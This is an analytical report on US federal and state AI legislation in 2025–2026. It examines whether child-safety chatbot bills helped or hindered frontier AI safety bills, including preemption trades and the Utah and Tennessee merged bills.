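By September the public debate was mostly about frontier AI. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about existential risk that went viral, the company's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes whether to slow development as the question that dominated US technology policy that month. This happened a few weeks after the committee approved the children's bills, which suggests that those bills had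 not used up the public's attention.

Attention did not lead to a markup of the children's bills, however. The Commerce Committee did meet within six weeks, on September 16, but the bill it approved, 18–10, was one by Cruz against "jawboning", which is government pressure on companies to remove speech.

Cantwell argued at that meeting that the bill could even make AI oversight harder. She said an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium, because no federal law sets standards for AI. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reported that the committee rejected her amendment 15–13. Cruz disagreed with Cantwell's reading but promised to work with her on how the bill applied to AI.

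Meanwhile, the frontier talks were going badly. On September 10, Semafor published *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later it published *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026), which still described the bill as the most likely vehicle for action that year. The senators disagreed about how far the bill should go and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

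On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the session between an election and the start of the new Congress. He added that he was "frustrated by that."

Other frontier bills had texts in September, and their sponsors tried to take them straight to the Senate floor. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent for a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. Unanimous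 consent takes almost no floor time, but a single senator can block it.

Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau and colleagues. Unlike the negotiators' bill in August, a frontier bill was ready this time, but it was held up by a senator's objection, not by a children's bill competing for time. The Senate passed a college sports bill 77–22 on September 28, so it still had time for bills that enough senators supported.

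The House was no quicker. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the September recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate".

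### Other reasons the frontier bills stalled

Cruz's own explanation was that the parties had not agreed. He made bipartisan agreement a condition in June, asked in mid-September "do we get bipartisan agreement?", and said two weeks later that they still had none. This explanation suits a chairman, because it divides the blame between the parties. Cruz also didn't always insist on agreement. The jawboning bill passed with ten votes against it, and in August he put the SCREEN Act, an age-check bill for pornography sites, to a vote that split 15–13 along party lines. (The committee will have to vote on that one again because of a rule about attendance in person.)

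His explanation is still the best available. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so a frontier bill with only Republican support would have failed there. Klobuchar, who had no reason to protect Cruz, also confirmed that the talks had stalled. Dropping KOSA from the agenda would not have settled the disagreements reported in July and September, which were about testing and how much power the government should have over a model's release.

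President Trump's opposition also mattered, especially in September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump calling the warnings about AI a "hoax" and posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A Republican senator who supported a frontier bill that week was contradicting the president shortly before an election. His opposition explains less about August, when the majority leader and the committee chairman were already writing a frontier bill.

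Trump may also have made a law seem less urgent. On September 29, the day Semafor reported the standstill, AI executives signed a voluntary accord with him on the safety of frontier models. The talks had already stalled, so the accord did not cause the standstill. But it resembles the voluntary programs that reduced demand for tough regulation in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments. A reluctant senator could more plausibly cite the accord than a children's chatbot bill as evidence that frontier risk was under control.

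The dispute over preemption hurt the FRONTIER Act, whose July version would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Some safety advocates and Democrats opposed it for that reason, according to Roll Call. Cantwell objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported in June that the same dispute was slowing the children's bills, so preemption does not explain why those bills got further in committee.

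The election also limited the time for passing a bill. On July 21 the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, by Duball's count. In the week of the children's markup, the Senate was also trying to pass a funding bill, sanctions on Russia, rules for cryptocurrency markets and dozens of nominations. By mid-September John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect an AI proposal to get a vote in the time available. Kennedy thought passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026).

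Children's bills could crowd out the frontier bill only if Congress was short of time, and the election shortened the time available, so the two explanations are compatible. But children's bills were one of many things competing for that time, and for most of September they did not take up much of it. The unresolved argument over testing and government power probably did the most to stop the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill. Trump's opposition then made a compromise less attractive to Republicans, and the election left no time to revive the bill. The children's bills may have delayed the frontier bill by a few weeks in the summer.

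### Whether any of the children's bills became law

None of the bills in the calendar appears to have become law by early December 2026. After the House approved its package in June, Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) both identified the competing Senate measure as an obstacle. The two chambers still disagreed about KOSA's duty of care.

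The Commerce Committee's vote in August did not resolve this. Between late September and November 19, the committee's Republicans announced Senate passage of bills on college sports, fishing, weather forecasting and boxing, but not of any of the four children's bills. Even if the Senate had passed KOSA by then, the House would have had to accept its duty of care or negotiate a compromise.

This is a poor result for safety advocates who supported the children's bills hoping they would set a precedent. The bills took up time in three committees and on the House floor but have not yet produced a federal statute that a frontier bill could build on. The rewritten texts can serve as a starting point next year, but they are worth much less than a law that courts and agencies are applying.

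The stalemate also weakens Leicht's version of the opposing case. Legislators could hardly have felt by September that they had dealt with AI, because Congress had not passed a narrow fix. Whether a federal chatbot law would make them lose interest in frontier bills remains untested.

### The lame duck and the new Congress

Cruz had left open the possibility of a frontier markup after the election. The committee met on November 18, but its Democrats boycotted the session, for the second time in that Congress. This was an unpromising start for a bill that depended on agreement between the parties. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier bills, and the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill was not among them.

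The SAFE AI Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, all go beyond the published plans and audits in the original FRONTIER Act. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and later a discussion draft. Warner's July bill of the same name is unrelated and concerns the federal government's own use of AI.

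Each of the three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which removes one objection to the July version.

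With only weeks left in the session, these proposals seem aimed at the next Congress. Unless Congress passes KOSA, the GUARD Act and the FRONTIER Act by early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and the children's bills will lose their procedural lead. KOSA may also lose its lead sponsor, Blackburn, because she ran for governor of Tennessee.

With Democrats in charge of both chambers, Cruz and Thune will no longer control the Senate schedule. Cantwell would normally take over the Commerce Committee. She has called for strong federal standards and independent testing, and did not take part in the negotiations that stalled in September. In the House, Johnson will lose the speaker's power to keep a bill off the floor. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI.

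The new majority will still need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. A veto looks less certain than it did in September, because the White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

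The next Congress could be a much better test of whether children's bills crowd out frontier bills. The committee will probably have children's bills that most members like and several frontier bills with finished texts. If Cantwell has the votes for one of those frontier bills but postpones it to make time for KOSA, the critics will have the example they lacked in 2026.

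## Whether child safety is traded for overriding state AI laws

Child-protection bills could weaken oversight of frontier AI if their supporters accept federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange for passing them. Such a deal could override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The White House and members of Congress have proposed several such deals since 2025, but none had become law by early December 2026.

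### How the bargain works

Many AI companies want federal preemption of state AI laws because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The Trump administration wants it in order to keep regulation light. But preemption is hard to pass on its own, because members of Congress would have to override laws their own states have adopted while offering voters nothing obvious in return.

Supporters of overriding state AI laws have tried to win votes in two ways. One is to attach a popular bill, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), so that a senator who votes against preemption also votes against a child-safety bill. The other is to exempt state child-safety laws from preemption, which removes their opponents' most effective argument.

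If Congress barred states from regulating AI developers but exempted child-protection laws, the companion-chatbot laws in Washington and Oregon would stay in force. The ban would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they protect the general public from catastrophic risk. The exemption would also weaken opposition to the ban, because parent groups would have less reason to spend money or call in favors to defend rules on how developers report safety incidents if the laws they supported were exempt.

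A ban on state AI laws with no child-safety exemption would give parent groups and safety advocates a reason to fight it together, even if they agree on little else, because both would lose state laws they support.

### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into their budget bill. Common Sense Media (2025) and Encode, along with the children's group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance, led 77 organizations in a letter against it. The letter was mostly about children, but the groups also objected that the ban would block state whistleblower protections, which SB 53 later provided. Adam Billen of Encode argued that technology companies already knew how to stall bills in Congress and now wanted to stop the states from acting too.

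The House passed the budget bill the day after the letter, with the ban still in it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, so a state could keep its AI laws if it gave up the funds. Marsha Blackburn objected. Her state, Tennessee, has a law that protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and she was also KOSA's lead sponsor.

At the end of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. However, the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any child-safety law that cost it money. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed KOSA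 and a federal privacy law.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Even Cruz voted to remove it, because once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had nothing to gain by casting a losing vote.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was yet law. The original ban would have blocked both until 2035. Until 2030, the compromise would have made California and New York choose between the broadband money and their frontier AI laws, and its exemption for children would not have covered those laws.

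The defeat of the ban on state AI laws is the best evidence that an alliance with child-safety groups protects frontier oversight. Those groups campaigned against the ban, which covered frontier laws, and Senator Blackburn gave children as one of her main reasons for rejecting the compromise that would have kept it alive. It is hard to say how much the coalition contributed, because 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. The outcome also depended on Blackburn finding the compromise's exemption for children too weak. She might have accepted a stronger one that did nothing to protect SB 53.

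### The exemption becomes White House policy

After Congress failed a second time to pass a ban on state AI laws, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told his advisers to draft a bill to override such laws. The order said the bill should not override state child-safety laws, but it made no such exception for state laws on catastrophic risk.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. But the order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order's child-safety exemption did not cover the task force's lawsuits. The order does not seem to have deterred many legislatures. Six months later, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

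The White House published its recommendations to Congress on March 20, 2026. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that the first section is about protecting children, which had not been a core part of the administration's AI strategy. That section explicitly protects state child-safety laws from preemption. CSET suggests the administration may have led with child protection because it recognized how much both parties care about the issue, or because it wanted to make preemption easier to accept by starting with proposals that hardly anyone opposes.

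The framework names three things that states should not regulate:

- AI development
- the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it
- developers' liability when someone else uses their models unlawfully

A law based on this list would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate how companies develop frontier models. The last item would also block much of the Future of Life Institute's template liability bill, because a state could not hold a developer responsible if a terrorist used its model to make a weapon.

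Safety advocates would have received almost nothing in exchange. On frontier risk, the framework only recommends that federal agencies understand and plan for national security considerations. CSET infers that the administration wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to regulate it itself.

Critics of child-protection bills can fairly cite this framework, because it gives child-safety groups what they need to stay out of the fight over state AI laws and leaves AI safety advocates to defend the frontier laws without them. The administration also treated frontier bills separately from child-protection bills in the states. Utah's 2026 frontier bill died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter calling it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

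### The offer to Blackburn

Blackburn's own draft, published two days before the White House framework, would have overridden state AI laws only where they conflicted with its protections. By June she was negotiating something broader. The White House wanted to block state AI regulation for three years, and in return Congress would pass KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age-verification requirement, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. (The NO FAKES Act would give people control over AI replicas of their voice and likeness.)

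These terms from the White House were close to what Blackburn had asked for a year earlier, when she named KOSA as a condition for blocking state laws. She could reasonably think that a national law protecting every child was worth a three-year pause in state lawmaking.

The deal would have been bad for state regulation of frontier AI. If Congress had passed the package that summer and the ban had covered AI development, California could not have enforced SB 53 until mid-2029, and the RAISE Act would have been blocked before it took effect. Frontier developers release several generations of models in three years. The reported terms included no federal duties on catastrophic risk in place of the state laws.

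Despite the negotiation, Congress had enacted neither KOSA nor a ban on state AI laws by early December. Cruz's committee had approved KOSA in August, separately from Blackburn's package.

This episode supports the critics more than any other, because it shows the popularity of a children's bill being used to advance preemption. But KOSA got through committee without the trade, so its supporters did not need to give up the state frontier AI laws to make progress. They may be more tempted to accept the trade if the bill keeps failing to become law.

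The talks apparently never got far enough to force child-safety groups to choose between passing KOSA and keeping SB 53. If they had publicly rejected KOSA to keep SB 53, that would have been strong evidence for the alliance. Free speech groups did object to the package, but they have little reason to care about frontier AI laws.

### What the bills in Congress would override

The children's bills themselves are unlikely to override state frontier AI laws. The GUARD Act leaves stronger state protections in place, and the Senate version of KOSA, as introduced, lets states set stricter protections for minors. But the version House Republicans proposed in December 2025, which later contributed to the House children's package, would have overridden any state law that "relates to" its provisions.

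That wording could override stronger state rules for social media, which is a good reason for parents to oppose it. It would not override SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a children's bill contains no provisions on catastrophic risk for those laws to relate to.

The frontier bills are a greater threat to state frontier laws. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026), the first version of Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's proposal, would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defines development as what a developer does before making a model available, including training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

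The draft would not affect laws of general applicability, existing rights to sue under state common law, or rules that apply once a model is in use, so it would not have stopped a lawsuit like the Raine family's. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concludes that state laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots would also have survived. The three state frontier laws would probably have been preempted. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" them, but the text does not distinguish this from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office also listed a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

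Although this clause of the draft did not mention children, it had much the same effect as a child-safety exemption, since most chatbot laws apply to products already on the market. But FPF explains that a chatbot law would be harder to defend if it required changes to how a company trains or tests a model before release. The original version of California's AB 1064, for example, required risk assessments and audits before release. The draft might therefore have overridden the children's laws that contribute most to frontier oversight while sparing those that contribute least.

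Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. The clause expressly preserves state laws that protect minors. According to the summary, it is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, so the word "new" apparently does not exempt laws already on the books. SB 53's whistleblower protections might survive because they fall outside the three areas.

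The June draft would have restricted the states for three years. The July bill would have restricted them permanently, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group also warned that loose drafting could extend the clause to state laws on AI safety for patients and consumers.

Trahan's November revision would keep stronger state standards, making the federal law a minimum that states can exceed. For example, New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while the June draft would have given them 15 days. Developers would still have to meet New York's deadline under a federal minimum, but a federal law that overrode stronger state standards would replace it with the longer one.

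The bill that Cruz was negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. It is unclear whether the bill would spare state child-safety laws.

| Proposal | State child-safety laws | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | New federal duties on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Exempt, unless too burdensome | Five-year block, or loss of broadband money | None |
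| White House framework, March 2026 | Exempt | Overridden | None |
| White House–Blackburn talks, June 2026 | Unclear | Probably blocked for three years | None reported |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Mostly unaffected | Overridden for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Exempt | Largely overridden, with no end date | As above, plus emergency orders |
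| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Stronger laws survive | Stronger rules survive | Federal evaluations, power to block models |

### The case for accepting a trade

Some safety advocates would give up state frontier AI laws for a good enough federal one. Only three states have such laws, and Congress could impose duties nationwide that most states do not. In a statement reposted by Capitol Releases, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

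The number of states with laws like SB 53 matters less than it seems, because every large developer wants to do business in California, and people in other states can also read the safety frameworks developers publish to comply with that law. The better argument for a federal law is that it could do things the state laws don't.

The FRONTIER Act would have required an annual independent audit of large developers' compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. The very largest developers would also have had to give licensed auditors continuing access to their records. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could have suspended its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would have lasted up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would have required a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could have faced a penalty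 of up to $10 million per violation per day.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds would also cover some companies that the state laws largely do not. A developer with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would count as large under the Act, but not under California's law, because the developer's revenue is below $500 million.

The FRONTIER Act also defines reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53. Its summary lists loss of control without SB 53's requirement of death or injury, so a developer would probably have had to report an incident like the 2026 hack involving OpenAI.

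Several people who had worried about the June draft welcomed the July bill. *What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Leicht thought it was "actually worth going for". Nathan Calvin of Encode called it a step in the right direction but said important problems remained. A sponsor's press release naturally leaves out the bill's opponents, but Public Knowledge, which opposed the June draft, later endorsed the FRONTIER Act, according to another release on Capitol Releases.

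The most serious objection was about timing. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up, while ARI read the preemption clause as taking effect immediately. On that reading, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be preempted years before part of their replacement existed. The June draft had a similar gap because it gave developers up to a year to hire an auditor. Its audit requirement also expired three years after enactment, so the audits might have lasted only about two years.

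AVERI, the auditing research institute that Miles Brundage founded, suggested keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. This would let Congress set a national standard without asking safety advocates to trust that a future administration would build the audit system. The November revision goes further by keeping stronger state rules permanently.

This trade differs from the one the White House offered Blackburn. Under the FRONTIER Act, people worried about catastrophic risk would give up state rules on it in exchange for federal ones. In the Blackburn deal, supporters of children's bills would have benefited, while people relying on SB 53 would have lost its protections. A safety advocate can therefore consistently support the first trade and oppose the second. The White House may prefer the second, since it has been "skeptical of any approach that imposes strict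 requirements on companies", according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

An alliance with child-safety groups can hinder good trades as well as bad ones. When the June draft came out, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption clause. Roll Call quotes Steinhauser's complaint that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection than the draft would. That was a weak objection to this clause, because most state chatbot laws would have survived it. The objection fits Leicht's worry that a broad coalition makes it harder for safety advocates to accept a narrow deal on frontier models.

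The same resistance may have improved the deal. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and over seven weeks she and Obernolte narrowed the clause. By November she had dropped the ceiling. If safety advocates had accepted the June terms, they would have gotten a worse deal, though a bill might have been moving through the House sooner.

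A federal floor would deny the companies much of what they wanted. At the end of November, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, was still arguing for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies that must still comply with New York's rules have less reason to support a federal frontier bill. If they put their effort into preemption instead, they will need to attach it to something popular, and KOSA will probably still be available.

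## What happened in states that considered both kinds of bill

State legislatures are a better test than Congress because several considered both kinds of bill in the same session and passed at least one. California and New York handled the two subjects in separate bills. Sponsors in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah tried to combine them, as Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* (2026) reported in February.

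| State | Child-protection chatbot bill | Frontier bill | Merged? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 243 and AB 1064 (2025); SB 1119 (2026) | SB 53 (2025); AI auditor laws (2026) | No | SB 53 signed September 29, 2025; SB 243 signed and AB 1064 vetoed October 13, 2025; auditor laws signed September 9, 2026; SB 1119 signed September 10, 2026 |
| New York | S 9051 | RAISE Act | No | RAISE Act signed December 2025, amended version March 27, 2026; S 9051 signed October 28, 2026 |
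| Illinois | SB 316 | SB 3312, then SB 315 | At first, in SB 3261 | No vote on SB 3261 by mid-May; SB 315 signed July 6, 2026 |
| Nebraska | Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act | None separate | Yes, in LB 1083 | Chatbot act signed April 17, 2026; LB 1083 not enacted |
| Tennessee | CHAT Act | None separate | Yes, in HB 1898 and SB 2171 | HB 1898 passed the House April 16, 2026; SB 2171 dead April 24; CHAT Act awaiting signature April 26 |
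| Utah | HB 438 | None separate | Yes, in HB 286 | House shelved HB 286 in February 2026; HB 438 had passed the House and a Senate committee by March 2 |

### California

In 2025 Governor Newsom had to decide on a frontier bill and two chatbot bills within a few weeks. He signed the frontier bill, SB 53, and two weeks later signed SB 243, one of the chatbot bills. According to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), SB 243 requires chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI, detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer people to help, and filter sexually explicit content for minors.

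Hours later Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In its final form, the bill would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to banning minors from using chatbots. He had treated the frontier AI bills the same way, vetoing the stricter SB 1047 in 2024 and signing the milder SB 53 a year later. He seems to prefer mild technology laws on any subject, and there is no sign that he traded action on one subject for action on the other.

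The 2026 laws are stricter. SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, sets time limits for minors, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Developers must also assess a model's risk to children, show how they tried to eliminate that risk and submit to an independent audit (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1064, also co-wrote SB 1119. The audits dropped from her earlier bill returned 19 months after she introduced it.

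The day before, Newsom had signed laws that require the state to write rules for independent organizations that evaluate the safety risks of AI models. The laws also create a registry of AI auditors, who must be financially independent of the companies they audit. Anthropic supported these laws.

Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media hoped that audits meant to protect children would help build a system of audits to protect everyone, and California has come closer to this than any other state. But it created the two sets of rules in separate bills, and the auditor laws do not seem to have needed the children's law to pass. The two kinds of auditing would become connected if the same firms did both, or if regulators borrowed standards from one for the other.

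### New York

New York adopted its strictest rules in the opposite order from the one the precedent argument predicts. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, six months before the legislature passed S 9051. (The state's 2025 budget had included a milder companion law for users of all ages, so the RAISE Act was not its first law on AI safety.)

S 9051 passed the Assembly 137–0 and the Senate 60–0, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Hochul signed it on October 28, a few days before she was up for re-election. The law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, flatter a child or encourage a child to keep secrets. Levy reports that the attorney general can seek money, the shutdown of a chatbot and the destruction of data.

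The bill is closer to a ban on the features that make chatbots companions than to a ban on companion chatbots for minors, as Tech Times called it, and a company could still offer children a chatbot without those features. LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must check ages by more than one method, including one that does not need a government ID. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum thinks several of the categories are broadly worded, which could make it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from a violation.

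Alex Bores sponsored both the RAISE Act and S 9051 in the New York Assembly. Attorney General Letitia James championed S 9051 and will enforce both laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. When her office investigates chatbots to protect children, it may well learn things about OpenAI or Google that help it enforce the RAISE Act.

Bores, however, was working on catastrophic risk before the companion bill existed, so that bill cannot have drawn him to the subject. If concern about one issue spread to the other in New York, it spread from frontier models to child safety. Levy also writes that the October signing came amid growing warnings about existential risk from AI, which suggests that alarm about frontier models made a children's bill more timely.

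### What Utah's merged bill required

Utah's HB 286 is the clearest attempt to address both child safety and frontier AI risk in one law. Its sponsor, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, drew on advice from AI experts and child-safety groups, according to Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

The January text of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan" on catastrophic risk. Its thresholds and most of the plan's required contents were the same as in SB 53.

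A developer would have needed a second document, a "child protection plan", if it ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The plan would have had to explain how the developer assessed and reduced risks to children, used outside assessors and responded to incidents. These risks covered anything the chatbot might do that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

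The rest of the bill mostly treated the two risks alike. Developers had to publish summaries of their assessments before releasing a new model, report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and make no misleading statements about either risk. Penalties could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

This puts the shared-tools argument into legislation. Fiefia connected the two issues on the House floor by telling the story of a teenager named Adam, who he said had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) quotes him saying that the company had rushed the chatbot out to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols", a failure that frontier transparency laws are meant to catch.

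The frontier half was also stronger than California's SB 53 in some respects. Developers had to report theft of model weights, or a loss of control that materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt. Whistleblower protection covered any employee of a frontier developer, whereas SB 53 covers only staff in safety roles.

The children's half covered only large frontier developers, so it would have applied to ChatGPT but probably not to Character.AI. The Illinois and Tennessee versions addressed this gap by setting a lower threshold for chatbots, $25 million in annual revenue. The GUARD Act has nearly the opposite problem.

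### The White House letter

HB 286 had strong support early on. A House committee approved it unanimously and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt endorsed it, according to Utah News Dispatch. In a January poll obtained by Deseret News (2026), more than 90% of Utah voters supported every part of the bill.

On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Utah Senate majority leader, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reason and suggested no changes. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as a sign that the administration was starting to intervene in the states. Days later the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside, and it never got a final vote. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the state Senate, but local reports say it stopped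 on the House floor.

HB 286's child-safety provisions did not protect it. Trump had promised in his December order to leave state child-safety laws alone, and Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the bill would have required a comprehensive child safety plan. Jennie DeSerio, whose son died by suicide after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about it, and eight other parents wrote to state leaders, asking them to reconsider and calling the bill "one of the most important AI safety bills in the country".

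House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids". Cullimore said it departed from Utah's practice of regulating particular uses of AI because it would shape the underlying technology. Both leaders were in effect objecting to the half of the bill on frontier AI. They backed another of Fiefia's bills, HB 438, which would prohibit chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and require consent before they use minors' data.

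The letter was probably the main reason the bill stopped. Nothing else reported in those few days explains why a bill with a unanimous committee vote lost its place on the floor, and Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns. But the leaders also had real objections of their own, which might have weakened the bill anyway and may explain why the leaders gave in so quickly.

Leicht's critique partly fits this case. Legislators under pressure to act on AI had a narrow children's bill available, HB 438, which let them drop the broader HB 286 without looking idle. But there is no reason to think that HB 286 would have survived without HB 438.

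### Tennessee, where the White House suggested changes

Tennessee's bill had the same two kinds of plan and mostly Republican sponsors. The White House handled it differently, according to Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigned for several of these bills. He told a state advisory council that the administration had reviewed the bill and the sponsors had incorporated its feedback. StateScoop could not establish which amendments came from the White House in its article *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*.

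Overall, the amendments narrowed the bill's frontier AI provisions more than its child-protection provisions. They limited the definition of catastrophic risk to more extreme harms and replaced full disclosure of internal safety practices with public summaries. They also exempted chatbots in video games and customer service, but other revisions strengthened the protections for minors. Critics of the alliance expect this kind of exchange, in which frontier rules get weaker while children's rules get stronger, although a sponsor might also see it as necessary to keep any frontier rules in a Republican state.

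Doris also argued that the bill fell within the administration's exemption for child-safety laws because it concerned children and transparency and did not tell companies how to build models. In Tennessee, merging the bills at least gave supporters of the frontier provisions an argument they would not have had for a frontier bill alone.

The Tennessee House passed HB1898 by 94–0 on April 16, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). Nobody had voted against it in committee either. But on April 15 the Senate had sent its version, SB2171, back to the Commerce and Labor Committee, and BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists that version as dead on April 24. The public record does not include the Senate's reason. Meanwhile, the legislature passed a separate chatbot bill, the Curbing Harmful AI Technology (CHAT) Act, and sent it to the governor, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation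 Week April 24 2026* (2026).

### Nebraska, where only the chatbot bill passed

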